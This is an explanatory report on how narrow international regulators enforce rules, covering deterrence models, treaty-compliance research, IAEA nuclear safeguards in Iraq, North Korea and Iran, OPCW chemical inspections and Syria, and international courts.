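# Coercive enforcement powers of narrow international regulators for emerging technologies

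## How international rules are enforced without a world government

A narrow international regulator, or narrow body, is an organisation that states create by treaty to deal with only one technology or one kind of harm. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Others cover chemical weapons and deep-seabed mining. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches one for AI that would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance.

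An international regulator's ability to act against rule-breakers depends on three powers. Inspection power is the right to enter sites, see records or test systems to check for breaches. Penalty power is the right to punish a breach, for example with a fine, a loss of rights or a trade restriction. Levy power is the right to collect money from states or firms according to a measured activity, such as tonnes emitted or ore mined. Ordinary membership dues are not levies in this sense because they don't depend on what members do. The World Health Organization, for example, sets its dues according to members' wealth and population. It has a small penalty power to enforce payment, since its assembly can suspend the vote of a member that does not pay, as Hathaway and Shapiro note in *Outcasting* (2011).

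Each power can apply to states or to firms. International law binds a state only with that state's consent, which *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) calls the most basic principle of international law. A body with power over states alone can penalise a government for failing to control a company, but it cannot act against the company itself. A body with supranational power can inspect or fine the company directly, without a further decision by the government. States, unlike companies, can also leave the treaty. In January 2026 the Harvard podcast CleanLaw (2026) discussed a White House announcement that the United States would withdraw from many agreements, including the UN climate convention.

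### Four routes to compliance

Within a country, police and bailiffs enforce the law, but international bodies have no equivalent. The founders of the United Nations intended its members to make troops available to the Security Council, but Hathaway and Shapiro point out that no member ever signed the agreement this required. That leaves four other possible sources of enforcement.

Most commonly, national courts and police enforce international rules as they would any other. Under MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, port officials can inspect a foreign tanker and forbid it to sail until its owner makes any needed repairs. If the crew tries to leave anyway, the port state can seize the ship.

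Members can also deny the offender a benefit they control. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, may trade certain chemicals only with one another.

A treaty may give an international body direct authority over firms. For example, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, can fine a company for joining a cartel without asking the government of the company's home country.

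Once the UN Security Council finds a threat to peace, it can order every UN member to impose sanctions, as it did in 1992 with flight and arms bans on Libya after the Lockerbie bombing. A decision needs nine of the council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. The IAEA depends on the council to act on breaches, because the agency can only report them to the council. Even when the council orders sanctions, each state has to carry them out itself, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

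The veto makes this route useless against a permanent member and unreliable against its friends. The veto can have an effect without being cast. In 1963 the council called for an arms embargo on South Africa over apartheid, but only a voluntary one. Britain and France objected to punitive sanctions and abstained. The council did not make the embargo compulsory until 1977.

### When a penalty deters

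Whichever route supplies the penalty, it deters only if cheating is a bad bet. Let *p* be the chance that the cheat is caught and punished, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from cheating. The condition is then

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a company can save $50 million by skipping a safety test, and inspectors discover one such breach in five. The fine has to exceed $250 million, since a fifth of $250 million is $50 million. With better inspectors, who catch every second breach, anything above $100 million is enough. But catching is not punishing. If inspectors find one breach in five and the authority that must impose the fine does so only half the time, *p* falls to one in ten and the fine has to exceed $500 million, which may be more than the company owns. (All this assumes that the company keeps its savings either way and cares only about the average outcome.)

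Both parts of *p* cause trouble in practice. Hathaway and Shapiro mention that rules against discharging oil at sea have long worked badly because investigators struggle to connect a slick with a ship, whereas an official in port can check a tanker's equipment and papers in an afternoon. On the second part, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that exposing a cheat matters mainly because of the reaction that follows. In their example, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, American officials missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept them from responding properly to those they knew about.

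Fining a state is rarely possible. What other states can do is stop cooperating with it for a while, and Downs and colleagues worked out how far that threat reaches. In their model two states have agreed to lower their tariffs, and each would gain in the short run by raising them again. If one does, both return to high tariffs for some number of periods. In the standard form of such a model, cheating does not pay as long as

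*g* < *l* × (*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δ*ᵀ)

where *g* is the one-off gain from cheating, *l* is the cheat's loss in each period of punishment, *T* is the number of those periods, and *δ* is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one. They set *δ* at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5%. Two periods of punishment then cost the cheat about 1.85 times *l*, and punishment for ever costs only 19 times *l*. So there is a ceiling. As the agreed tariff cuts get deeper, *g* grows faster than *l*, and eventually no punishment is long enough. In their example, with tariffs starting at 100%, a treaty that cuts them by 5% needs a threat of two periods of punishment. The deepest cut that even permanent punishment can sustain is 37.19%.

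The exact figures depend on functions that they chose for illustration. The general result, that a more demanding treaty needs stronger punishment behind it, depends less on that choice. They also stress that the punishment has to match what the cheater gains, not the harm to everyone else. This makes enforcement easier for some technologies. If a firm saves $1 million by a shortcut that endangers thousands of people, a fairly modest fine will stop it, provided that inspectors are sure to notice. Deterring a government that expects a decisive military advantage from the same shortcut would take a much heavier punishment.

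### Management or enforcement

Chayes and Chayes doubted that states often reason like the players in such a model. Governments do not constantly reassess the benefits and drawbacks of every treaty. Once they have ratified one, following it becomes routine, and an official who wants to break it has to win an argument first. Governments also helped to write the treaty, so it already suits them to some extent.

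The two traced most breaches to unclear language, to governments that lack the capacity to do what they promised, and to the years that a large social or economic change takes. Their best example of unclear language is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was barely defensible under the treaty. It then built one near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which was much harder to defend. Some observers thought that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged the later one, so the example fits somewhat awkwardly with a theory that plays down enforcement.

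Scholars of the managerial school, as Downs and colleagues named it, consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They prefer better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and openness about who is doing what. Their approach rests on the claim that states tend to comply with treaties. Chayes and Chayes offered this claim only as a useful working assumption, and held that nobody can measure the general level of compliance.

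Downs and colleagues did not dispute that compliance looks high, but they asked what states were complying with. They imagined a school board member who favours cutting music budgets. She finds that orchestras in her district, which have lost most of their rehearsals, play as few wrong notes in concerts as those in a district that kept them. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, states seldom negotiate treaties that they expect to break. The relevant measure is therefore what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

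By that measure, many well-kept treaties are shallow. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union left room for the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%, which matched what both sides already planned. Chayes and Chayes give an even clearer example in a footnote. Members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

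Trade enforcement, by contrast, became stronger as commitments deepened. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization (WTO), where rulings and retaliation go ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger enforcement. The naval treaty shows that states can violate a deep agreement that lacks enforcement. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size, which no ambiguity in the treaty's text can explain.

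Their theory is weakest in explaining the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers cut their arsenals deeply under treaties that had no enforcement provisions. They answer that the Soviet system was collapsing, so nobody knows what it would have built without the treaties. That is fair, but it leaves their theory without a clear test in arms control.

For a regulator of a dangerous technology, the argument for enforcement still counts for more than the managerial one, because the rules would require firms and governments to give up things they badly want. But the managerial school is right about governments that lack the means to comply, since fining a government that has no laboratory or trained inspectors will not lead it to acquire them.

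### Exclusion as a form of enforcement

The bodies that run deep treaties have no police, so any punishment these treaties need must come from others. Hathaway and Shapiro argue that outsiders provide it, mostly through "outcasting", which means denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation. Their model is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no king or police. A man who lost his case could become an outlaw, and the law forbade everyone else to help him. The WTO works on a similar principle. Its officials do not punish offenders themselves, but after a ruling the injured state may put up trade barriers against the offender, up to an approved amount. This is called authorised retaliation.

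Retaliation in kind fails when a treaty protects something everyone shares, because no sensible state would answer illegal pollution with more pollution. The remedy is to attach a separate private benefit to the treaty and withdraw that from offenders instead, as the ozone treaty does with trade. This is the most useful idea in *Outcasting* for anyone designing a narrow regulator, but it requires the members to control something that likely offenders want.

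Exclusion stops working when a state has little cooperation left to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro give Burma under its military government as an example of a state too isolated for further exclusion to matter. Exclusion also favours strong states. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but by 2011 it had not done so. The United States supplied 58.2% of Antigua's imports and provided the region's security, so Antigua had far more to lose from a quarrel. Exclusion also suspends the cooperation that the treaty exists to produce, so too much of it can make the treaty collapse. Most regimes that rely on exclusion therefore require a ruling before it can be used.

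*The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (2011), a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, questions whether the theory relies too heavily on the sovereign state as the foundation of international law. This concern has some force in technology, where companies do much of the development. But exclusion can also work on companies, as when a shipowner's tanker is barred from leaving port.

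### What the statistics say about enforcement clauses

The largest attempt to measure whether treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations among 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders. Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of these reported enough detail to be combined. The analysis covered 53 treaties. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty).

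In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that trade and finance treaties had consistently positive effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. For these five groups, they then compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. They define an enforcement mechanism as a provision for a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose, such as a financial penalty or expulsion from a treaty body. This is good evidence for the view of Downs and his co-authors, and a problem for the managerial school, whose preferred tool, transparency, showed no such link.

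This evidence is not proof, however, because states decide which treaties get sanctions and may accept them most readily where they already intend to comply. Political scientists had long debated this kind of selection bias. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that the bias is real but argues that a treaty can both screen for willing states and constrain them once they have joined. A Z-statistic also rises with sample size, so it is a better guide to whether an effect exists than to how large it is. The definition of enforcement also seems to have changed after the review was planned. The plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, specified a comparison by enforcement mechanism in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but it counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties.

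Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects when researchers evaluated a treaty from its signing than from ratification or entry into force. If treaties worked mainly through sanctions, one would expect the reverse, since no court or committee can impose anything before a treaty is in force. Poirier suggests that the negotiations, with their publicity and contact between governments, may matter more than the resulting law.

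Some specialists are more hopeful about soft methods. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a commentary on the new pandemic agreement, argues that various mechanisms have secured compliance even with soft international law. But it concedes that the main monitoring tool in that field is a self-assessment that states can manipulate.

Trade treaties did well with or without an enforcement mechanism, probably because trading partners can punish each other anyway. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* attributes this to reciprocity. Each WTO member opens its market in exchange for access to others, so each has a direct interest in the others' compliance. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. In disarmament, every state has a stake in whether any single state keeps its word, which is why independent inspection matters so much. Regulating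 technologies that one careless or hostile actor could use to harm everybody looks much more like disarmament than like trade.

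## International inspection of nuclear sites and chemical plants

Nuclear weapons gave governments their first reason to consider an international regulator with serious powers over a technology. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US proposal for such a regulator to a new UN commission on atomic energy.

### The Baruch Plan

A State Department committee had worked out most of the plan that spring, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its leading scientist. The committee did not believe inspection alone could work. An enrichment plant can serve a power station one year and a bomb programme the next, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions of the people running it. The committee therefore wanted an international authority to own or manage everything dangerous, from uranium mines to any reactor able to make bomb material. Governments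 and companies could do harmless work under licence. Any national enrichment plant would be a breach whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge intentions.

Baruch added punishment to the committee's plan, which had relied on early warning. Under that plan, a state that seized the authority's plants would need perhaps a year to make bombs, and others could use that time to respond. Baruch wanted punishment for violators to be certain, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto it. He limited this exception to the veto to atomic matters. His authority would have been a narrow body with free access for its inspectors, backed by an unusually strong power to penalize violators.

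The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of steps. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss control. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and uranium deposits to foreigners early, while the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, kept its bombs until the whole system was working. Moscow also expected Western countries to hold a majority on the authority, which would have run a sensitive part of Soviet industry. It regarded the veto as its main protection in the United Nations, where it was usually outvoted.

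The commission approved the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A gentler American offer would probably not have changed his mind. Still, the plan required the weaker side to submit to enforcement, mostly by countries friendly to the stronger side, before the stronger side disarmed, and few governments would have accepted those terms.

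### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a much smaller job. States keep their nuclear plants, and the agency checks what happens to the material in them. These checks, known as safeguards, spread to most of the world under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. All its parties except five recognised nuclear powers promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five, which are also the Security Council's permanent members, voluntarily offer the agency selected plants to inspect.

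A state starts by declaring its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. From then on it keeps accounts, which the agency audits. For each plant and period, inspectors work out

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

A plant that opens with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for. It may be stuck in the pipes or stolen, or someone may have misread a scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares such gaps with the amount needed for a first bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. Uranium-235 is the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much highly enriched uranium within a month.

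Accounting works less well in a big plant. If a plant extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it to within 1%, the margin of error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also seals containers and keeps cameras running where material could leave.

Routine inspections take place at agreed points in declared plants. A state can reject individual inspectors. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) defends this right as a "sovereign prerogative". If the agency needs to look elsewhere, it can ask for a special inspection, but it needs the state's consent. When a state refuses, the agency's Board of Governors can declare the access "essential and urgent", which obliges the state to allow it without delay. The agency has hardly ever used special inspections. It held one in Romania in 1992, at the invitation of the government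 that had replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's, and asked North Korea for one in 1993.

These older safeguards can show that declared material is where it should be, but they are poor at finding secret plants. The Additional Protocol, which the agency introduced in 1997, is meant to fix that. A state that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit such places at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, since microscopic particles can reveal what kind of uranium someone handled there years earlier.

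The protocol is optional, and even where it applies, the IAEA is slow to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2025 it reached that conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*. Without the protocol, the agency can confirm only that the material a state has declared is in peaceful use, as it did for 31 states in 2024.

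The Director General takes suspected breaches to the agency's 35-country board. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of these countries hold their seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, while the agency's members elect the other 22 for two years. The board can find a state non-compliant by a simple majority of those voting, and no country has a veto. It then calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the breach to the agency's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, where the permanent members do have a veto.

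### What the agency can withhold, and what it can afford

The IAEA has some penalties of its own. The board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment the agency supplied. The General Conference, where all members sit, can suspend the membership rights of a persistent violator. But losing technical assistance matters little to a government that wants a bomb. In 2007 the board froze or limited 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects in Iran, with no visible effect on Iranian enrichment. When the board stopped most aid to North Korea in 1994, North Korea left the agency within days.

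Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency that fall far behind with their dues lose their vote, as in the World Health Organization. This penalty applies without any argument about blame. In June 2026, one member of the agency's board could not take part in a vote on Iran because of arrears (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also ran nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images. Its inspectors covered more than 1,300 sites in 2024, so an average site gets a little over two visits a year. Safeguards cost about €150 million a year in the early 2020s,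 well over a third of the agency's regular budget. That is cheap for a worldwide inspectorate, but the funding is not secure. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid dues for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for the year. Dues are not a levy on nuclear activity, so the agency's income does not rise when a new reactor adds to its work.

### Iraq and North Korea

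In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year and found Iraq's declared uranium in place. Iraq was secretly working on enrichment at the time, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA learned the extent of this work only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire resolution of April 1991 allowed the IAEA and a special UN commission to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Iraqi soldiers still fired over the heads of one team that was trying to photograph enrichment equipment on lorries, and held another in a Baghdad car park for four days because of the documents it had found. Iraq generally yielded in the end, under an oil embargo and the threat of American air attack. By the end of 1992 the inspectors had destroyed the main nuclear weapons facilities.

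Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. In March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq that month anyway. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991, so the inspectors had been right, but this did not help when powerful governments preferred not to rely on them. Their success is also weak evidence of how well ordinary inspection works, because Iraq was a defeated country under embargo.

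The agency detected North Korea's cheating by normal means. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The inspectors' samples contained plutonium of several different ages, which meant that North Korea had separated it more than once. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two places where it suspected North Korea was hiding waste from the separation. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board found it in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, but China opposed sanctions and the Council only urged North Korea to reconsider.

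A direct deal with the United States in 1994, which offered fuel oil and two power reactors, stopped North Korea's plutonium work for a while. After that deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its final withdrawal from the treaty a month later. The board referred the case again in February 2003. The council imposed its first sanctions in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. Inspectors returned under another deal in 2007 and had to leave again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

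North Korea's chance of being detected was high, but a penalty in time to matter was very unlikely. It could also leave the treaty legally by giving three months' notice, and keep the plants it had built as a member.

### Iran

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed breaches. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left this deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first but gradually dropped them, and in February 2021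 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% by June 2025. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% uranium-235, and most of the work of enriching uranium to that level is done by the time it reaches 60%. The stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten times the 25 kg that the agency counts as enough for a bomb.

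On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The finding concerned activities going back decades. Inspectors had detected uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and the agency believed that one of them, Varamin, had housed a pilot plant from 1999 to 2003. The board found that Iran had failed in its duties and that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", but it did not accuse Iran of building a bomb.

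Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks hit seven plants that held nuclear material. By the end of the month the agency had pulled out all its inspectors. Before the strikes it had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% uranium, but it has not been able to verify any since. Iran had told the agency on 12 June about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit the day the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

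UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 under a procedure set up with the 2015 nuclear deal. The Security Council resolution endorsing the deal had suspended the sanctions without abolishing them. If a party to the deal complained to the council, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto continued suspension, so the veto worked against the accused state. Britain, France and Germany complained in August, and Russia and China could not gather enough votes to stop the process. Russia and China rejected the result as unlawful, which matters because each state has to carry out UN sanctions itself. The procedure was still cleverly designed, because governments agreed on the penalty while they were on good terms, and after a complaint it took effect unless the council acted.

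Inspectors did not return to Iran's bombed sites. Iran had suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, then agreed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Cairo on 9 September on how visits could resume. It declared that agreement void in November, after the agency's board passed a resolution criticizing it. Iran still let inspectors into undamaged facilities. Newsday reported that by February 2026 they had visited each of these at least once, except an unfinished power station at Karun. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, starting a longer war. In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting.

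The board referred Iran to the Security Council for the second time on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The council met to discuss the referral in October, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto any sanctions. The clause that bypassed their veto in 2025 expired in October 2025.

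Iran disputes both the original finding and the later charge that it is obstructing inspectors. In its reply to the assessment behind the finding, Iran's mission argued that the board had closed these questions in 2015 and that the agency had reopened them using forged material from Israel, an enemy state. It said Varamin had produced sodium sulphate and Turquzabad, another of the sites, was an ordinary warehouse district. It blamed sabotage for the uranium particles. It also pointed out that the NPT does not forbid enrichment to 60% and that the agency had found no evidence of diversion to military use.

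Iran blames the attackers for the breakdown in access. Its ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". In November 2026 Iran refused to discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening further strikes on its nuclear facilities. It also worried that others would misuse what inspectors learned. At the end of the month the head of its nuclear programme demanded that the agency condemn the attacks before any inspections (Benari, 2026, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*).

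The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this stonewalling. They and the agency hold that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, whatever has happened to it. The four governments cite the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, as saying that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out of the damaged plants. Western officials also suspect that the old uranium traces come from a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

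Iran cannot blame the strikes for the breaches the board described, because the board made its finding the day before the first bombs fell. Iran has a stronger case on the missing uranium, because inspectors were checking that stock until the attacks. Grossi himself recalled earlier resolutions by the agency's members that such attacks violate international law. Iran also has a practical reason for silence, since a government that expects more bombing will hesitate to tell anyone where its uranium is. It still has a legal duty to report, but inspection depends on the inspected state believing that openness is safer than secrecy, and Iran has had good reason to doubt that since June 2025.

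### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons outright for all 193 member states, great powers as well as small ones. It also allows international inspections of private industry, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. Schedule 1 covers substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. A state may hold no more than a tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such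 as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed.

Companies report their production to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors may then visit plants above certain sizes. For most Schedule 2 chemicals the threshold is 10 tonnes a year, and the plant gets 48 hours' notice. For Schedule 3 chemicals the threshold is 200 tonnes a year, and the plant gets five days' notice. Large plants that make other organic chemicals are also open to inspection, because some could switch to making weapons ingredients fairly quickly. The inspectors tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Before the Covid-19 pandemic they carried out about 240 industrial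 inspections a year, among roughly 5,000 sites open to inspection. Most plants could therefore expect to wait many years for a visit, though Schedule 2 plants were inspected more often.

Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets, since a visitor who sees the temperature, pressure and catalyst of a process may be able to copy it. Negotiators responded with managed access, which lets the inspected side limit what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still check what they came to check. Staff can cover control panels, log out of computers and remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons. If inspectors take a sample, the company can insist on an analysis that shows only whether scheduled chemicals are present. In a building with many similar rooms, inspectors may have to pick a few at random. When the company blocks one way of checking something, it has to make a reasonable effort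 to offer another.

Industry helped design these rules. The main American chemical trade association took part in trial inspections during the negotiations and later lobbied for ratification. Its members also had a commercial motive. The convention restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with non-parties, so American exporters would have lost sales if the United States had stayed out.

The OPCW cannot punish a company. Each party has to make the convention's bans part of its criminal law and prosecute offenders itself, and governments have written exceptions into that law. The American act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives no party that right. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

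### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

The convention has a much stronger tool for suspected cheating at undeclared sites, the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one at any site in another party's territory, and the accused state may not refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council (31 of 41 members) vote within 12 hours to stop the request as frivolous or abusive. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It can negotiate how close inspectors get, but must let them inside the perimeter, under managed access, within 108 hours of their arrival.

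Wasil and colleagues list challenge inspections among the OPCW's activities, and the organisation regularly rehearses them. But no party requested one in the convention's first 28 years, up to 2025, even though the United States has repeatedly accused other parties, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the convention.

Requesting a challenge inspection is risky for the accusing state. It may have to reveal secret intelligence to identify the right building. The accused state could empty a laboratory in the four and a half days before inspectors get access, and inspectors who then find nothing have in effect cleared it. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive military sites. Each year without a challenge makes the first one look more hostile.

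Governments have chosen gentler procedures than challenge inspections. After someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018, Britain invited the OPCW to analyse samples on British soil and did not ask for an inspection in Russia. After the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 states sent Russia formal questions under the convention in 2021, and Russia answered with questions of its own. The threat of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating, as the drafters hoped, but it is probably weak because nobody has carried it out in almost three decades.

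### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States was threatening air strikes, and Russia brokered Syria's accession to avert them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. Ships had removed all of it by June 2014, during the civil war, and destruction finished in early 2016. No other inspected state has given up such a large stock so quickly under pressure. That pressure came from American forces and from Russia, Syria's main ally, while the convention supplied the procedure and the inspectors.

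Syria's declaration was false. Syrian forces later attacked with chlorine, which is not a scheduled chemical because it is so common, and in April 2017 they attacked Khan Shaykhun with sarin. The Security Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Later that year Russia vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW team that had been identifying the perpetrators, which ended the team's work.

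In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks without the Security Council, a step that the IAEA's members have not tried. Its new investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021, after Syria missed a deadline to declare its remaining weapons, the members took away its vote and its right to hold office in the organisation, which they had never done to any state before. In November 2023 they recommended that governments restrict exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria.

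These decisions needed only a two-thirds majority, so Russia could not block them. But they came years after the attacks and did the Syrian government very little harm, since a vote in The Hague did not threaten its survival. The fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 finally opened the country to inspectors. The new authorities invited the OPCW in, and it estimated that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in the weapons programme, far more than Assad's government had declared.

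## International courts and the execution of their judgments

In the nuclear and chemical regimes, governments vote on whether another member has broken the rules, and they vote with their alliances in mind. In a court, judges make that decision. Three courts or court-like systems cover most of the world. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states on any question of international law, the World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on trade disputes between its members, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for atrocities. Some more specialised courts can do more. For example, the European Union's court can fine member states, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber can hear cases between mining companies and their regulator.

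| | Whose consent it needs | What it can order | Who carries out the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICJ | Both states, in advance or for the case | An end to the breach, compensation | The losing state; the Security Council may step in |
| WTO | None beyond membership | A change of policy, then permission to retaliate | The losing state, or the injured state through tariffs |
| ICC | The state where the crime took place or the suspect's own state, unless the Security Council refers the case | Arrest, prison, fines, reparations to victims | The police of whatever country the suspect is in |

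### The International Court of Justice

The ICJ can hear a case against a state only if that state has consented. Two states can submit a dispute jointly, or a treaty can give the court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's meaning. A state can also declare that it accepts the court's jurisdiction in general over disputes with any other state that has done the same. About 75 states have made such a declaration, many with exceptions. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council with one in force.

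Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind only the parties to the case. The court usually decides which side is right and orders the loser to stop its unlawful conduct, but it can also award money. In February 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million, in five annual instalments, for the harm Uganda's army had done there. Uganda paid the first instalment that September.

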